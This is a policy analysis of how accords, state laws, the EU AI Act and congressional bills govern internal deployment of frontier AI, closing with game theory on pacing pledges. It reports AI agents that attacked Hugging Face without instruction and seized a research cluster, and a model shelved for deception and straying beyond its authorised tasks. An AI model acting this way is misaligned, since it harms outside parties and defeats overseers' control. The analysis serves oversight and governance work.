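### Did the July incident cross OpenAI's critical threshold?

A promise to stop can lead to disputes when it depends on the judgement of the company that made it, as happened with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks in its framework, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. A model reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if,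 given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

The case for a breach rests mainly on the second definition. The agents attacked a real company without being asked to, and kept going until they broke in. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered this the first real case of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had long feared. A model that can do this by accident might do considerably more for someone who wants it to.

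However, a break-in at one company is little evidence that the agents could breach "many" critical systems, and Hugging Face may not have been a well-defended target in the sense OpenAI meant. It is also unclear whether the agents' methods were new, and whether the threshold should apply to a single agent or to the whole group of about 700 that joined the attack. The incident is strong evidence of a loss of control, in that the agents would attack outsiders when they shouldn't, but weaker evidence that they had the ability to defeat the hardest targets.

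The framework's text therefore leaves open whether the agents had reached the "critical" threshold. Outside experts could suspect that they had, but only OpenAI had the authority to decide. OpenAI's pause on the research model after the attack resembled what the framework would have required. But a finding of "critical" would have committed OpenAI to a halt until it met a published condition, whereas it could end a voluntary pause whenever it liked.

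### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government spent much of 2026 seeking voluntary arrangements with AI companies. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government (CGTN, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. In early August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. But the rules Nolan (2026) described were not public, so outsiders could not check whether anyone followed them.

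The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and very short. Trump and representatives of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. Four were chief executives of companies that build frontier models: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang signed for the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI. Trump prefers the term, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

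webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, describes the text in detail. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
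2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. In the final clause, they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

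The first layer covers training, so it applies to a model before anyone decides whether to release it. Monitoring at that stage could catch a dangerous ability early. The accord does not specify whether "deployment" includes internal deployment, but excluding it would be a strange reading, because a company would then monitor a model during training, stop while its own staff used it, and resume at release.

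The second layer could have helped in July, because a team assigned to look for gaps in monitoring might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the attack. Someone would also have had to act on the team's warning. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

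The accord's omissions matter more for internal deployment. It sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop training or using a model, no deadline for hiring an auditor or forming a committee, and no penalty for failing to do either. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, not whether the company should be using the model at all. A company with excellent monitoring could start using a new model to develop its successor on the day training ended and still comply with all four layers.

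The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them. The committee's power also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who try to stop a project he supports.

The promise to prevent unintended hacking is the most demanding in the accord, because it commits companies to a result. Three of the six signatories had already reported such failures. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed outside systems without permission, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. A company that fails again will have broken its promise, but the accord specifies no consequences.

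Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that he also called it almost a constitution. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

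The accord may not have changed much. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Earlier the same month, for instance, Anthropic had promised outside evaluators continuing access. Companies that had done less probably have to change more to meet the accord. Critics can also now hold all six companies, including xAI, which was late with its own framework, to the same list. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

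### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, governments and companies signed another declaration at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The French and Dutch governments published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Unlike the Accord, the declaration explicitly mentions internal use. Developers promise to implement ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", and give restrictions and pauses as examples.

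A company needs a working shutdown mechanism before it can restrict a model in an emergency. Stopping hundreds of agents spread across a research cluster may be difficult, particularly if they have gained control of the cluster, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the signatories promised only to have the mechanism and did not agree on when to use it, so a company could keep its promise without ever shutting down a model.

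Other parts of the declaration are weaker than they appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing practices, which lets a company carry on as before. They only "recognize" the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and of protecting researchers who report problems. The signatories do commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. That could become a serious obligation, but it adds little in countries with no such standards for internal use.

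Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. The list of signatories is uncertain. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, while the Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, without Sakana. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and neither list includes xAI or Nvidia. So only two of the six companies in the White House Accord also promised to be able to shut down their models during internal use.

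### When companies held back

Companies sometimes restrain themselves at a commercial cost, even when no promise requires it. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for more safety testing. It gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market. But the delay applied only to release, and Anthropic's staff could still use the model.

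OpenAI made a similar choice in 2026. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Giving up a planned release is expensive for a company competing with Anthropic and Google for customers, and the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can change what it sells.

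Withholding a deceptive model from customers is much weaker evidence about internal deployment, because the model may still have access to the company's own code. A model that strays beyond its authorised tasks may be more dangerous in a research cluster than in a chat window. OpenAI would have had good reasons to keep studying the model, since its developers needed to know what had gone wrong. But a promise not to release such a model doesn't specify what else staff may use it for in the meantime.

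OpenAI did restrict internal work in response to the Hugging Face attack. It locked away a research model that no customer was waiting for and paused training, so the disruption fell on its own research. But it acted only after the agents had broken into another company and after it had missed earlier warning signs.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks over safety concerns, as Ortutay reported, and the model slipped to January 2027. It also paused general releases of new models to customers. These two steps have very different effects on internal deployment. Delaying training postpones all internal use of the new model, including research on its successor. A pause on general releases still lets employees use the models the company already has. If training continues during the pause, the gap between what staff have and what the public can see may even widen.

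The six-week delay was three times as long as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It was also stricter for the one model it affected, because staff could not use that model even for safety work. But the delay happened only once, at a time Anthropic chose, whereas the waiting period applies to each new frontier model. As far as is known, research with the older models also continued during the delay, so the next model may have been better prepared when its training began.

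Anthropic's restraint may have less flattering explanations. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive asked for laws that would bind its rivals, and a public sacrifice helps both its reputation and the argument for those laws. A delay can also hide ordinary technical problems. The delay was real either way, and investors would normally prefer a company to ship its products on time. But these possible motives and problems make it hard to predict what Anthropic will do when a delay would mean losing the lead.

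The timing of Anthropic's delay also complicates the criticism of its 2026 policy. The delay came roughly nine months after the company gave up its firm promise to stop training when safety measures were inadequate, so the company evidently could hold back without that promise in force. But nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the old promise would have required a longer or earlier delay, because the old test no longer applied.

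## What existing and proposed laws require

Unlike a voluntary commitment, a law still binds a company when a rival pulls ahead. But most laws on frontier AI so far require companies to disclose their activities rather than stop them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier developers, but none lets an official order a company to stop using a model internally. The European Union's AI Act contains powers that might allow such an order, but it is unclear whether they cover internal AI research. The clearest power to forbid internal use is in a bill that Congress has not passed.

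### Who has to comply

Each of these laws and bills determines which models it covers mainly by how much computation was used to train them. Several American ones impose the heavier duties only on companies with a lot of money.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
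| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can add others | Every provider of such a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
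| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in the Senate | 10^26 operations | Every developer of such a model |

The revenue tests weaken the state laws' coverage of companies that use their models only internally. A company that raised billions from investors, sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would have almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, began with roughly that plan. In California, such a company would have to report serious incidents but would be exempt from the duties concerning internal use, which apply only to large developers. A research lab inside a large company would not benefit, because the laws also count affiliates' revenue.

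### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers internal work in its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that attacks a power grid from inside its developer's network would clearly count. The definition is a poor fit for the slower danger that people gradually stop understanding how AI systems build their successors, because that may involve no incident until very late.

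A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. Kwon and Casper identify the parts that concern internal use. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also review its assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can sue those that don't. This gives some legal force to commitments such as OpenAI's promise to halt development when a model reaches a critical level of ability. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wanted to keep using a risky model could therefore amend its framework first.

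Every three months, a large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. Even the standard schedule is slow compared with AI research. A company that finishes a model every 60 days could start using one the day after it files a summary and finish the next a month before the following summary is due.

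California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test injured nobody. An incident also occurs if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this exception applies.

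Under SB 53, the public learns much less than the state does. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and a company must publish a transparency report on a particular model only when it deploys that model. Anyone can read Anthropic's general description of how it handles internal risk, but the law does not require the company to publish anything about a model it uses only internally. Much of the law's effect also depends on how California applies it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

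### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

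As amended, the act has almost the same provisions on internal use as SB 53, including the quarterly summaries and the word "extensively". It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. The act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company kept a research model on computers outside New York but its engineers in the state used it remotely, the state could argue that the model was operating in New York.

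Illinois has enacted the third of these laws, SB 315. In September 2026, sponsors of all three laws described them as the strongest state laws on frontier AI safety in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, finds the Illinois law similar to the other two, with one large difference: developers in Illinois must have a third party evaluate them. The California and New York bills both included such a requirement at some stage, but lawmakers removed it. Developers in California only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

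An outside auditor may discover that a company has ignored its own framework. But the Illinois law, like the other two, doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down fully. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required this. It would also have barred developers from using a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The only exceptions were training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered using a model for research on its successor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. This helps explain why the laws that passed change internal deployment so little.

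### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and they treat internal deployment differently. A system is a model together with the software and tools that make it usable. The rules for systems apply once a company places a system on the EU market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use". The duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places the model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it to someone else.

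Kwon and Casper connect the two sets of rules through Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent has access to code, tools and computing clusters, so it is a system. On this reading, the model inside it has to meet the act's duties even if it is never sold.

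An exception in the same recital weakens the argument. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research agents are not essential, because customers would still have today's chatbot if the agents stopped work. The broader reading seems better, though, because the agents are building the next product, and a developer that stopped improving its models would soon struggle to sell anything. It is still a weak basis for regulating research, because a recital guides courts in reading the articles but cannot create a duty on its own.

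The act has two narrow exemptions for research. The first covers research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, but an agent that does daily work for the company has already entered service. The second covers systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this second exemption covers models built to study safety, for example, but not systems that speed up the development of commercial ones.

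The act's geographic limits may matter more than any of these exemptions. The own-use rule concerns use within the EU, but the leading American companies do much of their research in the United States. The act can also apply to systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU. This might cover code that agents write in California and engineers run in Dublin, but it would be hard to apply to agents whose results never leave the Californian cluster.

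Companies that sell a model in Europe have clearer duties. Those that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to assess and reduce systemic risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including before release. Systemic risks are the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Signatories also promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. No American state has a rule this close to a ban on risky internal use, but the companies decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

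The Code also gives European officials much less information about models that stay inside the company. A company must submit a detailed report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities, only when it places the model on the market. Otherwise, officials mainly receive reports of serious incidents and the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Such reports would probably not have described the abilities of the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the act still binds it.

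### Three gaps in these laws

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and European laws with the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as they stood in January 2026. They found that the laws are often unclear about whether they cover internal use, that they rely on assessments made at particular moments although internal systems keep changing, and that regulators cannot independently learn what systems companies are running. The texts largely support these findings, some more strongly than others.

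The state laws are unclear because neither California nor New York defines the word "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. One agent with permission to start training runs might be more dangerous than a thousand that summarise meetings, but its use would be less extensive by most measures. This problem affects the quarterly summaries less, because they cover assessments of risk from internal use whether or not that use is extensive.

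Kwon and Casper suggest two other kinds of trigger. A law could apply when a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This would closely match the risk, but regulators would have to rely on the company's description of the system. A law could instead apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. That is easier to verify and would stop a company from describing months of heavy use as testing, but it could also cover a harmless model that summarises large numbers of meetings. Using both triggers could cover dangerous systems that use little computing power, as well as heavy use that a company failed to describe honestly.

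An assessment made at one point in time can become outdated as the system changes. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can judge each change too small to count as substantial, because it sets the criteria. The EU's Code addresses this better, because giving a system access to new tools or more computing power in operation can require an updated assessment before any fixed date. However, the company still decides whether the change has materially undermined its earlier conclusions.

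To request documents, a regulator has to know which developers to ask and which models to ask about. New York's registry lists the developers, but companies such as OpenAI and Google are easy to identify without it. It is harder to learn which models the companies use internally and how capable those models are. The information gap remains because the registry does not record this.

European law goes somewhat further by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen well before release. Whether this applies to a model the provider never intends to sell depends on how the same dispute over Recital 97 is resolved. California and New York receive only regular summaries of internal use, without the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides a way to verify them. Kwon and Casper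 propose adding the data and methods to these confidential reports. That would be a modest legal change, but the states would also need staff who could interpret what they received.

### Can any law now in force forbid internal use?

Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law lets an official forbid internal use, nor will the RAISE Act when it takes effect. A California court could penalise a company for ignoring a halt that its own framework required, but the state could not impose a halt that the framework did not require.

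The EU forbids some internal uses outright. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, whether it bought the system or built it. National authorities can prohibit or restrict putting other systems into service if a system presents a risk and breaks the AI Act's rules, and the company fails to correct it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require providers of general-purpose models to reduce serious systemic risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the market, and a recall achieves little if the company has used the model only internally. An order to reduce a risk is more promising, since it could in principle include limits on internal use, but the Commission would first have to show that the act covered the model.

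The United States has restricted access to particular models without an AI safety law. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. Read literally, the directive would include Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could restrict internal use as well as sales. But it did not limit what the models could be used for, so a team of American citizens could have gone on using Mythos to develop its successor.

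### The FRONTIER Act

CSIS's June study found that a legal duty to be able to shut models down had lost support. The Hugging Face attack revived the idea within weeks. On July 23, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, announced the same day, contains such a power (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

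The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mostly resembles California's SB 53 but adds more checking. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A large developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and an outside auditor would check each year that the developer followed the framework. The developer would also register with the Department of Commerce and send it quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Changing that schedule would require the department's agreement, whereas a developer in California only has to announce a different schedule.

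The bill also defines an incident more broadly, to include any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. The July attack would almost certainly qualify, but a report then would have changed little because OpenAI soon disclosed the attack anyway. The deadline would have mattered if it had applied from late May, when one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that a few agents reaching the internet did not qualify.

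The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The bill states that the assessor's work covers internal use as well as release. The assessor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If it determined that a changed model or a new ability had made its earlier conclusions invalid, it would have seven days to issue a new report. This rule deals with changes between assessments better than anything in the other American texts.

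The bill requires ongoing assessment and access on request, but not a permanent place for assessors inside the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) goes further than the bill's text when it says companies must embed outside evaluators in their development process. Under the bill, assessors also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue strongly that almost any internal research model passes this test, because a system that might speed up medicine or safety research has enormous expected benefits.

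After each report, the company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The company could keep using the model during this time. Under the bill, later regulations would specify when fixes become mandatory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix what the testers find.

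The assessments would also start late. The Department of Commerce would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the department took the full 180 days and granted a licence the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. If the bill were enacted in January 2027, the duty would begin in mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI's March 2028 target for a fully automated AI researcher.

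### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to every developer of such a model, regardless of revenue. The Secretary could limit an order to certain purposes, for example by forbidding a developer's staff to use a model for AI research while letting them continue to study its faults.

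The Secretary would first have to issue a provisional order, normally after warning the company and giving it a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The company could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A provisional order lapses within 45 days, so if the company waited until day 10 and the Secretary used the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. After the lapse, the Secretary could not issue a final order on the same facts, because a final order requires a provisional one in effect and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on those facts.

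A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A federal court in Washington could set the order aside. These limits address a reasonable fear that officials would use the power to punish companies they disliked. They would also make it hard to restrict a model for long if the danger was real but difficult to document.

The order would also cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. This wording leaves a gap for recursive self-improvement. If a model invented a better training method before the Secretary banned the model, the company could use that method to train a successor on none of the banned model's outputs, and the order would not automatically apply to the successor. The Secretary could still add the successor by name, but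 only if someone told the department about it.

The threshold would be difficult to meet. Catastrophic risk has nearly the same meaning as in California, and it must be present or impending. The damage at Hugging Face was modest, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that further use of the agents could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Amodei's forecast of far greater damage concerned more capable agents six to twelve months later, which might be too far off to count as impending. The power is much less useful for a model whose danger is that it will help build something more dangerous than for one that has already shown it can do great harm.

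The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders under the bill as the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties like those in their current frontier AI laws.

OpenAI endorsed the bill in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), even though it would let the government stop OpenAI's own research. OpenAI may have preferred one federal law to several state ones. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could apply before anyone had identified an imminent catastrophe.

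### Other proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, which are central worries about internal deployment.

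The bill's enforcement does not match this aim. Kwon and Casper point out that it forbids a developer to deploy a model without complying, but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally would probably still have to take part in the programme, but if it refused, the ban would only stop it from releasing a model it did not want to release. If the definition included internal use, the ban would be one of the strongest restrictions in any of these proposals, because a company would have to comply before its own staff could use the model.

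Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban. Unlike an emergency order, a general ban would not require an official to find a particular model dangerous first. Its effect on internal deployment would depend on what it prohibited. A ban on releasing certain models would still let companies use them for research, while a ban on developing them would also prevent internal use. Either would need a precise definition of the forbidden models, and a development ban would be harder to enforce because violations would happen out of public view.

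### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government should have more power to block deployment than either existing law or the proposals then in Congress provided. Amodei turned this position into five principles for legislation in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

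1. Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, training and internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
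4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first principle would tie an assessment to each new internal deployment, which the state laws do not do. In a fast research cycle, this assessment could come weeks before the next quarterly summary. But this requires an identifiable moment of deployment, which Kwon and Casper doubt exists, because a model may pass gradually from experiments to work the company depends on. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the assessment before any employee uses the model for anything but testing.

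The second principle's power to block is wider than the FRONTIER Act's, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. It would cover a model that was accelerating research dangerously but had not yet attacked anything. Officials could also abuse the wider standard more easily. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which could include the hearings, written findings and expiry dates in the House bill. Combining those procedures with the wider standard would be a sensible compromise, provided the law listed the kinds of evidence that show a risk is unacceptable.

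The bill's use of outside assessors is close to the third principle, but nothing in the bill corresponds to the last two. The FRONTIER Act regulates risks that someone has found in a company or a model. A speed limit applies even when no one has found such a risk, so it is the bigger departure from existing law.

None of the federal proposals was close to passing in early December 2026. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September, some meant to help the industry grow. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill this Congress does not pass lapses in early January,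 and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress that month and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, so Democrats would need enough Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate on safety.

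In their September statement, Bores and the other sponsors of the three state laws wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the frontier companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that third parties could verify, and to treat it as a supplement to legislation.

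## How competition and antitrust law limit joint restraint

A pacing agreement like the one state legislators requested in September 2026 faces two obstacles. Each company may gain by breaking it or by refusing to go first. American antitrust law also restricts what competitors may agree on, and the monitoring and penalties needed to enforce an agreement increase the legal risk. A statute avoids much of this trouble in the United States, but neither a statute nor a pledge binds developers in China.

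### Why a company may refuse to go first

Suppose two companies pledge to keep each new model out of AI research for 60 days. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what one company gains in each case.

| | The other company keeps the pledge | The other company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| This company keeps the pledge | 3 | 0 |
| This company breaks it | 5 | 1 |

Breaking the pledge gives a company a higher payoff whether the other company keeps it (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). If both reason this way, each ends up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies in the summer of 2026. The dilemma explains how a company can sincerely support a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone. When both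 companies are racing and each gets 1, an enforced rule raises a company's payoff to 3, while restraining itself alone lowers it to 0.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that each company may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going. He cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

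The payoffs may be less harsh than this. A company that fears a catastrophe might get only 2 from cheating on a rival that keeps its word, because cheating would make the race more dangerous. It would then prefer to keep the pledge if its rival did, but not if it were the only one, so it has to estimate the probability p that the rival will keep it. Keeping the pledge yields 3p on average, and breaking it yields 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so keeping it is better only if p is more than one half. This company needs reassurance that its rival will keep the pledge more than it needs a threat of punishment.

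Anthropic's public position fits this second version. In a June 2026 essay that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But a company with the original payoffs could say the same thing to get its rivals to stop, so the statement alone doesn't show which payoffs Anthropic has.

### When a repeated pledge holds

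The companies finish new models every few months, so each can see how its rival behaved and respond. Suppose a company values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a breach goes unnoticed for k periods, after which the other company stops cooperating for good.

Keeping the pledge pays 3 in every period, which is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it pays 5 for k periods and 1 in every later period, which is worth [5(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d). The pledge holds if keeping it is worth at least as much:

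3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, and therefore d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In other words, the company has to value a payoff at the time of discovery at least half as much as one today. If its rival takes one period to notice, d has to be at least 0.5, which is easy to satisfy. If the rival takes three periods, the minimum rises to about 0.79, and if it takes twelve, to about 0.94.

Hidden internal use makes k large. A rival can see a forbidden release the day it happens, but there is no public trace if a team starts using a new model to build its successor on day 10 instead of day 60. The successor may arrive early or be unexpectedly good, though more chips or a clever idea could also explain that. The public learned only after about ten months that OpenAI had fallen short of its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. If each period is one month, a ten-month delay means k = 10, which requires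 d to be at least 0.93.

If a company retaliates against a suspected breach on weak evidence, it may end a pledge that everyone was keeping, but waiting for proof makes k larger. Embedded evaluators could help with both problems by finding breaches sooner and clearing companies that had kept the pledge.

### More companies and a single winner

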